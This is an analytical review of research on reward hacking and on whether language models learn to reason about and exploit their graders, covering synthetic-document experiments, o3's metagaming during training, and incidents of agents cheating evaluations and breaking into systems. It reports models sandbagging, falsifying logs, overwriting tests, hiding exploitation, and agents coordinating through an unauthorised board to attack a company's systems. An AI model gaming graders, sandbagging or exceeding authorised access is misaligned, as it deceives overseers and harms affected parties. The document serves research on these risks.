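A gold score that falls while the grader's score rises is evidence about the grader's errors. Suppose the grader's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of grader score then comes with half a point of gold score on average, so selecting for higher grader scores never lowers the average gold score. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so either the noise has a different distribution or the grader systematically overrates certain answers.

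The gold score also falls under best-of-n sampling, so the fall is not evidence that the policy models the grader. Best-of-n selection happens outside the policy, which receives no updates and gets no information about which answer was chosen. If the policy writes some answers that the grader overrates, the gold score will rise and then fall as n increases.

A policy can exploit its reward while ignoring obvious information about its grader. In the gridworld Absent Supervisor, a shortcut costs the agent observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. An agent that modelled the scoring would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models without training them, and all four preferred the shortcut in both cases. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden score. This gap is large,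 but there was no sign that the model's behaviour depended on the supervisor.

High hidden scores can be equally misleading. In another game, a safe agent should let its designers interrupt it. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored almost perfectly, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish policies that exaggerate surface features, such as length or politeness, from policies that treat the grader as something to manipulate. They argue that more capable policies under stronger optimisation progress from the first kind to the second. An exploitation curve combines both kinds in a single number, so it cannot show whether this progression took place.

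Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave undeserved credit. In about a third, it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it credited something the answer did not state, and in the rest it accepted a match that was too loose. These proportions barely changed during training, although the number of cases increased under the weak verifier. It seems more likely that the policy exploited the same faults more often than that it discovered a new strategy. But the categories describe the verifier's mistakes, and a policy that reasoned about the verifier might exploit the same ones.

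Mahmoud and colleagues also measured whether a policy that hadn't seen the rubric came to write like one that had. They placed the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and calculated how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. They call this difference the self-internalization gap, although it measures how similar the outputs are, not whether the policy has adopted the rubric as a goal. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the verifier's score kept rising. The later gains therefore didn't come from writing more like a policy that had seen the rubric, which is evidence against the policy learning the written objective better. The result doesn't show whether the policy was learning how the verifier makes mistakes.

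The experiments of Eshuijs and colleagues come closest to testing whether a policy models its grader, because the user supplies the reward and the policy learns to treat users differently. A policy that encourages only approval-seeking users might be inferring what each user will reward, or it might have learned to associate a certain writing style directly with an encouraging reply, without representing reward. Distinguishing these explanations would take a contrastive test like that of Højmark and colleagues, applied to the policy's beliefs about the user.

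## What a language model knows about graders before reinforcement learning

An agent trained from scratch has to build any concept of a grader from its reward signal, but a language model can acquire one during pretraining. In this first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, including research papers on reward models, code for software tests and accounts of programs that cheated to raise their scores. Reinforcement learning then only has to make the model use these concepts more often. In the toy models, this head start corresponds to a higher starting probability of reasoning about reward.

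Capacity may matter most here, because a larger model can store more facts about graders and may be better at applying them to its own situation. Storing a fact and applying it are different abilities. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an actor who has amnesia. He may read that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but he won't look for the medication until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might store many facts about how developers score language models without applying them to the answer it is writing.

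### Using facts that are absent from the prompt

Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training when the prompt doesn't contain them. Berglund and colleagues tested it by finetuning models (training them further) on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked each model to respond as Pangolin to an ordinary question in English. The finetuning data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the prompt didn't mention German. The researchers also wanted the models to answer without first writing out their reasoning, because people could read that reasoning and notice what the models knew.

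Finetuning on 300 copies of each description raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, only from 2% to at most 6%. With 300 paraphrases instead of copies, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples for three other chatbots, which showed that descriptions predict behaviour, raised it to 37%.

Accuracy increased with model size, but a second experiment on the same family of models found a much weaker trend. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) finetuned models on examples that followed a pattern and on statements that conflicted with it. In some runs, 80% of the example teachers from European countries were men, while separate statements claimed that nearly all teachers in one European country, which was absent from the examples, were women. Meinke and Evans measured how far the statements shifted the model's log-odds towards the stated claim.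 The last column of the table converts this shift into a probability for a model that would otherwise give the stated answer 20% of the time.

| GPT-3 model size (parameters) | Accuracy at acting on a description (Berglund and colleagues) | Shift in log-odds towards a stated fact (Meinke and Evans) | Probability after the shift, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 10% | 0.31 | 25% |
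| 1.3 billion | 14% | 0.18 | 23% |
| 6.7 billion | 29% | 0.36 | 26% |
| 175 billion | 37% | 0.52 | 30% |

A model more than 400 times as large was only slightly more responsive to the stated fact. Model family mattered more than size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 shifted by 1.46, almost three times as much as the largest GPT-3 model, while the 13-billion-parameter version shifted by 0.99.

The two experiments probably gave different results because Meinke and Evans's models had learned a competing pattern, whereas nothing in Berglund and colleagues' data suggested a different way for Pangolin to answer. A language model in reinforcement learning may also have well-practised habits that conflict with what it knows about its grader. If so, a larger model's extra knowledge might change its behaviour very little at first.

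The increase in the first experiment also has more than one cause. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a chatbot's description when asked about it, so the main difficulty was acting on the description. Smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the prompt stated them outright, which accounts for some of the increase. The results are averaged over tasks that differed widely. For example, the largest GPT-3 model always produced one chatbot's fixed phrase but never answered in German with the standard prompt.

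These results are from 2023 and are a poor guide to the abilities of current models, which usually reason in writing before they answer. A model that can write down a relevant fact and then work from it doesn't need to do everything in one step. Later research has also found that models can learn facts that no document states. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models on data points that each gave only partial information about a concept, and the models worked out the concept and used it in other tasks. A policy might similarly infer a grader's preferences from many scored examples without reading a description of the grader.

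### How a stored fact can change what reinforcement learning finds

Berglund and colleagues also tested how background knowledge affects reinforcement learning. They finetuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on all the chatbot descriptions, and another copy on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. They then trained both copies to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward:

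R = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the review is in German, otherwise 0)

The sentiment score lies between 0 and 1, so a German review earns at least ten times as much as the best English one. The prompt was in English, and the copy that had never read about Pangolin didn't find the bonus. It learned to write increasingly positive reviews, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The copy that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, and its reward reached 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs.

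Both copies had the same capacity and received the same reward, so the descriptions caused the difference. The descriptions contained no information about the reward, but they made German answers likely enough for the model to try a few, which the reward then reinforced. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge can help a policy find an exploit, but not that the policy represented its grader.

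A further test suggests that the policy had mostly learned a narrow habit. Another invented chatbot was described as speaking Spanish. If training had strengthened a general tendency to follow such descriptions, the model should have answered in Spanish more often when prompted as that chatbot. The proportion of Spanish answers rose only from 0.01% to 0.15%.

### Documents about reward hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information directly about reward. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated two large sets of invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. In one set, Claude cares about maximising reward above all else and always exploits flaws in its scoring. In the other, Claude never exploits such flaws and aims to fulfil the user's intent. The two sets discuss reward hacking about equally often, and neither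 contains examples of it. The researchers then continued training pretrained models on one set or the other. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning, and Højmark and colleagues later used it to measure reward-seeking.

The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. They let each model reason in a scratchpad and told it that nobody would monitor what it wrote there. Other language models classified the answers and the reasoning. The following results are for XL, the largest model in a series of increasing size, and for a separate Claude Haiku model.

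| Model and measure | Before the documents | After documents where Claude hacks | After documents where Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about maximising reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about maximising reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

After training on the pro-hacking documents, larger models showed bigger increases in reward-focused reasoning. The increase in hacking did not consistently grow with model size, and the second-largest model showed no increase. The reasoning result is some of the most direct evidence that capacity helps a model use training text about graders, although it comes from a preliminary report on a few models.

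The anti-hacking documents made the XL model hack less often but, unexpectedly, reason about reward more. The researchers think this happened because some of the documents claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A model that accepted this claim could seek reward by behaving well.

The experiment doesn't establish which part of the documents changed the behaviour. The pro-hacking set included claims about the grader, such as that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit, and about Claude's character. A model could have hacked more because it believed its grader had flaws, or because it was imitating the Claude in the documents. Separating these explanations would require documents that describe a faulty grader but don't mention how Claude responds to it.

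The differences in hacking became small after Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models more realistic training, either on conversations or by reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The most serious behaviour, overwriting the tests that graded the model's code, fell from 0.09% of attempts to about zero.

The documents still mattered during later training, even though their effects on behaviour were weak. In a follow-up, Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents and then on helpful answers, after which all the models rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. Every model hacked more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. So knowledge from before reinforcement learning can influence which way of earning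 reward the training strengthens, even when that knowledge has little visible effect beforehand. The starting proportions have a similar influence in Geodesic's model of competing motives.

Hu and colleagues used an unusually high concentration of documents at the end of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text about AI throughout pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested each one on thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable and a harmful action, involving deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up only about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

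Some of these differences lasted through later training on conversations and preferences. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added positive documents. Documents about badly behaved AI had a less consistent effect. Before the later training, they raised the rate from 45% to 51%, but afterwards the model trained with them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues used only one model size and didn't test knowledge of graders, but their results support the more general point that even a small part of the pretraining text can influence how a model acts as an AI assistant.

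### A model that acts on what it knows about its grader

A stronger test is whether a policy will exploit a grader's preference when training has never rewarded it for doing so. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model in 2025 that did this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

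Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on documents about roughly 50 supposed biases of reward models. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then sampled several answers to each of many questions and counted how many biases each answer exploited. They trained the model to prefer the answers with the highest counts, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They held back five biases and removed any training example where one of them seemed relevant. Finally, they trained the model to deny that it was exploiting the biases.

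After the preference training, the model exploited the five held-back biases more often. It had received no reward for doing so, and its only information about those biases came from the documents. It must have combined a tendency learned from exploiting the other biases with stored facts about what reward models score highly. This comes close to demonstrating directly that a policy can model its objective, because a separate habit for each rewarded behaviour would not have produced the unrewarded ones.

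The model may instead have learned to do whatever the documents described, whether or not they were about reward models. To check this, the researchers placed news articles in the prompt, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, and then asked about an unrelated article. A policy that follows its grader should respond more to the reward model's preference than to the reviewer's. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training for the earlier model, a version of Claude Haiku, but only slightly for Llama, where the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The Llama model clearly acted on biases it had read about, but the evidence that it followed reward models in particular is weak.

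The training method also affected the result. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-back biases less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect their filter missed some examples where a held-back bias was relevant but unused, and that imitating them taught the model to ignore the bias. Preference training avoids this problem if neither answer in a pair uses the bias, because the model then learns only from how the two answers differ.

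The researchers induced this behaviour by supplying the facts about the grader and a reward for acting on them. They even supplied the motive, by generating many of the training answers with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. Their experiment shows that a large language model can learn to act on a general model of its grader. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a policy, or whether a smaller model could learn the same thing.

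### Supplying the knowledge and letting reinforcement learning do the rest

A more natural experiment only tells the model how to cheat and lets reinforcement learning strengthen its use of that knowledge. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with coding environments from the company's real training, describing ways to cheat the tests either in the prompt or in synthetic documents. They reported that models which learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models and training code that anyone can inspect (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

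The study used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. About 70,000 documents described three ways to make a programming test report success without solving the problem. After training on them, the models mentioned these methods in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%, but they almost never used the methods when given a coding problem and no hints.

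Reinforcement learning changed this for both Olmo models, which learned to cheat in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat. When the prompt also described the methods, all four models learned to cheat, even though it asked them not to. The GPT-OSS models could therefore use the methods, but without a reminder they may have tried them too rarely for training to reinforce them.

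The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to cheat while the smaller GPT-OSS model did not, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Their earlier training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI had already fully trained the GPT-OSS models as assistants, whereas the Olmo models came straight from pretraining and received only a short course of instruction. Earlier safety training may have made cheating very rare in the GPT-OSS models, as it apparently did with harmful replies in the chat models that Eshuijs and colleagues studied.

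Two adjustments helped produce cheating, and both are consistent with the toy models. When the model's knowledge came only from documents, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more attempts at each problem, so that rare strategies would appear more often. They also chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, so solving them honestly took much more skill than cheating.

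The replication found weaker evidence that misbehaviour spread to other situations. In the runs that relied on documents, most of the increase in misbehaviour came from one test, which measures whether a model will frame a colleague. One Olmo model did so in 65% of cases, but no model that had learned to cheat exceeded 15% on any other test. In two of the four models, the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the later misbehaviour may therefore have come from the documents rather than from learning to cheat.

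Neither experiment shows that the policies represented their grader when they cheated. With only three methods available, a model could memorise each one and use it without representing how the tests work. Golechha and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, that a much wider range of exploits would make memorisation harder and favour a general reward-seeking strategy. *Physics of RL* predicts the same for varied environments.

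## Reasoning about graders as reinforcement learning continues

In the document experiments, researchers supplied the facts about graders and often set up training that could reward a model for using them. Most reinforcement learning is instead meant to make a model better at coding, mathematics and other work. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines whether reasoning about graders increases anyway. OpenAI published the study and is working with Apollo Research to find out how such reasoning emerges.

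The study covers part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it answers. This part was reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. The checkpoints are all the same size, so capacity can't explain the differences between them.

### What increased during o3's training

The researchers tested the checkpoints on alignment evaluations, which tempt the model to do something its developers wouldn't want, such as falsifying a log. They also tested them on capability evaluations, which were difficult engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. On the alignment evaluations, the model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of samples early in this training and in 20.6% by the end, although the training had included no alignment environments. The figure stayed at zero on the capability evaluations,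 so the model hadn't just started mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

Metagaming, or reasoning about outside feedback and oversight in general, increased on both kinds of evaluation, according to an automated monitor that read the chains of thought. For example, a late checkpoint working on an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. This counts as metagaming because it concerns how someone will score the work, even though it has nothing to do with alignment tests. Metagaming can also be inaccurate, as when a model correctly identifies an alignment evaluation but wrongly concludes that the evaluation rewards following every instruction.

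The model also used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often as training went on, and these words increasingly referred to something outside the scenario. On the five alignment evaluations that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, the model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently using the research group's name for anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice these terms, so a search for words such as "grader" would have missed some of the increase.

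The model seems to have begun using its knowledge more often without gaining much new knowledge. Its accuracy at judging whether transcripts came from real use or an evaluation didn't improve significantly over the same period. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, training raised the probability of reasoning about reward.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the increase seen in o3 also appears in more recent OpenAI training runs. They also saw more reasoning about the reward process when they gave safety-trained models further capability training, but they haven't studied that result in depth.

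### Longer reasoning and test recognition are not enough to explain it

Reinforcement learning often makes chains of thought longer, so metagaming could appear in more samples simply because the model writes more. To check this explanation, the researchers used Log Falsification, an evaluation in which the model records measurements that exceed a required limit and has a strong incentive to falsify them. The proportion of samples with metagaming rose steadily during training, while the average length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

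A second comparison changed the model's incentives. In Sandbagging QA, the model answers questions and learns that a score above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment, which gives it a possible reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. The researchers also wrote a reversed version in which a score below the threshold prevents deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training in the original version but not in the reversed one, and this held under many definitions of such reasoning.

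Both versions tell the model that it is being evaluated, so recognising an evaluation can't explain the difference. In the reversed version, answering correctly is both the task and the way to be deployed, so the model has little to deliberate about. It may reason about what its evaluators want mainly when the task and its consequences favour different answers.

Some other tasks produced almost no metagaming. One of the researchers later listed very simple Python problems, open questions about AI research in a chat, and tasks where the user explicitly permits an action that might otherwise seem alarming. The researcher informally suggested that a model trained only on outcomes learns to think about feedback where doing so would have been useful in training, and that it would be of little use on a simple Python problem.

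### More reasoning about reward without more reward hacking

The model was learning to think about its graders during this period, but successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments. The gridworld agents, in contrast, exploited their reward while ignoring an obvious supervisor.

Training may have strengthened this reasoning because the reasoning helped the model do the work properly. A programmer who expects hidden tests, for example, may handle more unusual inputs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider metagaming broadly useful for earning reward, but they don't compare the scores of attempts with and without it. That comparison would give an estimate of the skill gap that the *Physics of RL* model depends on. The study also follows a single training run and doesn't vary the number of environments, so it can't show whether the variety of environments, the amount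 of training or something else caused the increase.

The rate of misaligned actions didn't closely track the reasoning. In one evaluation, the model fills in a private survey that will influence its future powers and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Reasoning about oversight and reward increased in this evaluation, but the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it started. In many of the other alignment evaluations, that rate rose or stayed similarly high.

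The model also showed no sign of adopting a generally malicious character when the researchers ran some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used to detect misbehaviour spreading from reward hacking. Other training can change behaviour more clearly. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models' compliance depend more on whether they were under oversight, even though the training didn't reward scheming.

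The o3 transcripts show that the model represented possible graders, at least in writing. Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints from the same training run to test whether its actions also depended on what it believed about those graders.

### A reward hint that contradicts the user

Long scenarios are hard to interpret because the model may be reasoning about whether they are real. A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a much simpler test. The model has to output a number, and a field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the user's instruction. The gaming rate is the proportion of answers that follow the hint. The researchers compared an early checkpoint from capability training, a late one, and the production version of o3.

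They first changed the name of the field. The model followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", and did so more as training continued, but it didn't follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". So its behaviour depended on what the label meant, and it wasn't simply following any conspicuous hint.

Rewording the instructions changed the gaming rate considerably, but the late checkpoint always had a higher rate than either the early checkpoint or production o3. The absolute rate in any one version of the test is therefore less informative than the order of the three models.

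The researchers then encoded the hint in a programming language known for being almost unreadable. The late checkpoint worked out the meaning through reasoning alone and still followed the hint. A fixed reaction to a familiar phrase does not easily explain this, because the model had to recover the phrase before it could react to it.

A model might also follow the hint because it takes the field for an instruction from the developer that outranks the user's. To test for this confusion, the researchers told the model that exploiting the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to do it. Even with the most emphatic wording, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint. The model was somewhat sensitive to the stated probability of an audit, but it sometimes followed the hint even when told that an audit was almost certain. When the researchers told the late checkpoint that a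 human would review the reasoning behind any violation, its gaming rate still didn't fall to zero, and in some transcripts it concluded that the threat was a bluff.

These results concern how a model interprets a contradictory prompt. The post points out that adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will believe it. A model that suspects a trick may discount the prohibition as easily as the threat of review.

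Readers of the post disagreed about what motive the behaviour reveals. One commenter argued that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would take such obvious bait, and that a schemer, or a model that wanted influence after deployment, would avoid exposing itself for so little. One of the researchers replied that no existing test can show which kind of model this was. Before safety training, the model had experienced little pressure to appear aligned. It might also have judged, perhaps correctly, that misbehaving in a toy test wouldn't lead its developers to retrain it. The commenter still thought that a coherent schemer would be unwise to follow the hint.

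### What changed after safety training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the late capability checkpoint with OpenAI's deployed o3 model, which had been through safety training. The results differed greatly between evaluations.

| Evaluation | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
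| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Sandbagging QA is one of the few cases where both measures rose. The deployed model seems to have sandbagged at least partly out of concern about restrictions on its deployment or capabilities, and it continued to sandbag when the researchers varied the scenario in many ways.

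The fall in Log Falsification has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest records because its developers want honesty, or it may have learned which behaviour earns approval in such scenarios and stopped writing about how it knows. Both would produce good behaviour on the test, but only the first gives the model a reason to stay honest when it believes nobody is checking.

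Safety training can produce the second result without anyone intending it. If a model misjudges what an alignment environment rewards, training can correct the mistake by slightly changing what the model expects of the grader, which may be a smaller change than replacing the reasoning with concern for the user. Directly penalising the written reasoning may also teach the model to leave it out. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are therefore using the reasoning that o3 still writes down to check other detection methods while they can. Evidence about awareness that a model doesn't express has to come from the network's internal activity.

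In the toy environment, production o3 followed the hint less than the late checkpoint. One researcher was sure that safety training had not completely removed the tendency, but didn't know how much of it the training had removed and how much it had only masked. When production o3 declined to follow the hint, its chain of thought often discussed at length the possibility of an alignment test. The researchers hadn't yet tested whether those thoughts caused it to decline.

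Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples come from different models, so the figures aren't comparable. Both figures include only cases that an automated system flagged first, and neither would include a model that thinks about its grader silently.

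### Disagreement over the transcripts

One critic of the study objected to the concept of metagaming. Its definition depends on what lies outside the scenario's narrative, but a model sees only the text of the prompt. Two people might write nearly the same coding prompt, one thinking of the grading as a separate matter and the other expecting the model to consider how its work will be judged. The same reasoning would count as metagaming only in the first case. To work out which case it is in, the model has to think about who wrote the prompt and why, which already takes it outside the scenario.

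The critic's main example was a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The question presents a text and asks whether it is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The late checkpoint reasoned at length about what the question's author might have meant and tried to remember which dataset it came from. The critic had done much the same to find the official answer, and couldn't see what a model that avoided metagaming should do instead.

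One of the study's co-authors replied that the transcript was included as an example of reasoning too tangled to classify as aligned or misaligned, not as a typical case, and accepted that the text should have explained this. The co-author agreed that the field needs better definitions but defended the basic category, because in many other transcripts the model reasons about monitors and rewards that the task never mentions. The study had also stated that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

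The criticism casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the trend. An unclear boundary makes a rate of 58% hard to interpret, but the researchers applied the same monitor to every checkpoint, and the reversed incentive made a difference under many definitions. A change in the model's writing style could still have affected the monitor's judgements.

The critic also doubted that "evaluation" is a useful category, since whether a prompt is an evaluation depends on the sender's intentions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had reached a similar view by experiment, concluding that the distinction between evaluation and deployment was the wrong one for this model. When they altered the model's internal activity along a direction meant to separate the two, the effects were inconsistent, and in some cases pushing either way removed the misaligned behaviour.

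A second disagreement was about how widely models pursue reward. The critic distinguished learned reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward, and counted irritating verbal habits as reflexes because a model repeats them even after agreeing that the user dislikes them. The critic suggested that models flexibly pursue reward mainly in situations that resemble a graded exercise, and cited as evidence long experience of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, for software work in which it never seemed to cheat.

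The author thought this relied too heavily on one person's experience, since other users report regular reward hacking in everyday coding. The author also cited the contrastive experiments as evidence that models adapt to their beliefs about the grader. The critic already accepted those experiments, so the remaining dispute is about where and how often such behaviour occurs. Another commenter noted that graded exercises also tend to be long tasks with no human involvement, so length and autonomy might explain the difference. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same task with and without a visible score and varying how often a person checks its progress.

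### Evidence from newer models

Unlike o3 during its capability training, some newer models combine reasoning about evaluation with frequent exploitation. When METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). METR counted as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy that the task ruled out.

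The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's ability. METR usually estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the attempts with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
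| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a reliable measurement. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a related tendency in coding tasks, where GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's request more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

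METR also observed that the model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The same ambiguity arises in Log Falsification, but there it concerns one test rather than a whole model.

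The following month, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must attack a target through a specified weakness and retrieve secret data. Many of the agents involved had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

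The agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They could already produce the secret data without completing the task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the data in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting that data.

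This mistake suggests that beliefs about the scorer guided the agents. They kept working to meet a requirement that existed only in those beliefs, which came from a document they had read during the task. A policy that had only learned to produce whatever the scorer accepts would have had no reason to continue. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. In the cases METR examined, their written reasoning was always about the automated scorer and never about deceiving people.

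The incident can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR's transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board. To analyse the transcripts, METR also relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident doesn't extend the o3 findings on the effect of continued training.

Anthropic has looked at whether a different kind of reasoning changes over training. In 2026, it assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first accepted the model's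 statements as its beliefs, but now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing with its task.

Such biased reasoning also appeared in Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs, but it didn't become more common as training continued. The difference from o3 could have several causes, since the companies used different models and training environments and measured different things. Thinking about a grader may also help a model earn reward in many environments where misreading evidence does not. Anthropic found that adding more alignment environments to training reduced the biased reasoning.

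Developers have begun to report metagaming in the documents they release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates written reasoning about grading and reward from oversight gaming, and warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That is about twice the final figure for o3's capability training, but the two results come from different tests of models at different stages. Measuring a trend would require running the same evaluations on successive checkpoints of Astra, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3.

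## Testing whether behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader

o3 wrote about its graders more often as its capability training continued, but its written reasoning does not reliably show why it acts as it does. A more direct test is to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues did this with four checkpoints from the same training run, all taken before any safety training.

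### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method is called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. It trains two copies of a model on invented documents that describe opposite preferences. Most of the experiments concern three choices of style in the programming language Python:

- A programmer can build a list with a comprehension, which is a single compact expression, or with a for-loop that adds one item at a time.
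- Text can go in single or double quotes.
- Code can catch an error and return a fallback value, or stop as soon as something goes wrong.

Neither option is more correct, so a model that only wants to write working code has little reason to switch.

The researchers also chose four authorities that might have preferences about style. The grader is an automated process that OpenAI supposedly uses to score code during reinforcement learning. The users are the worldwide community of programmers who work with AI assistants, and OpenAI's leadership represents the developer. The fourth authority, an invented European Union law, serves as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while coding.

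To compare the grader with users on comprehensions, the researchers:

1. describe one world where the grader prefers comprehensions and another where users prefer for-loops;
2. have a language model extract facts from each description and expand them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers;
3. finetune one copy of the model on both sets together, about 20 million tokens (fragments of words) in all;
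4. finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped;
5. give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preference, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues call the difference the grader gap:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer for-loops) − (rate when those preferences are reversed)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores the documents would have a gap near zero.

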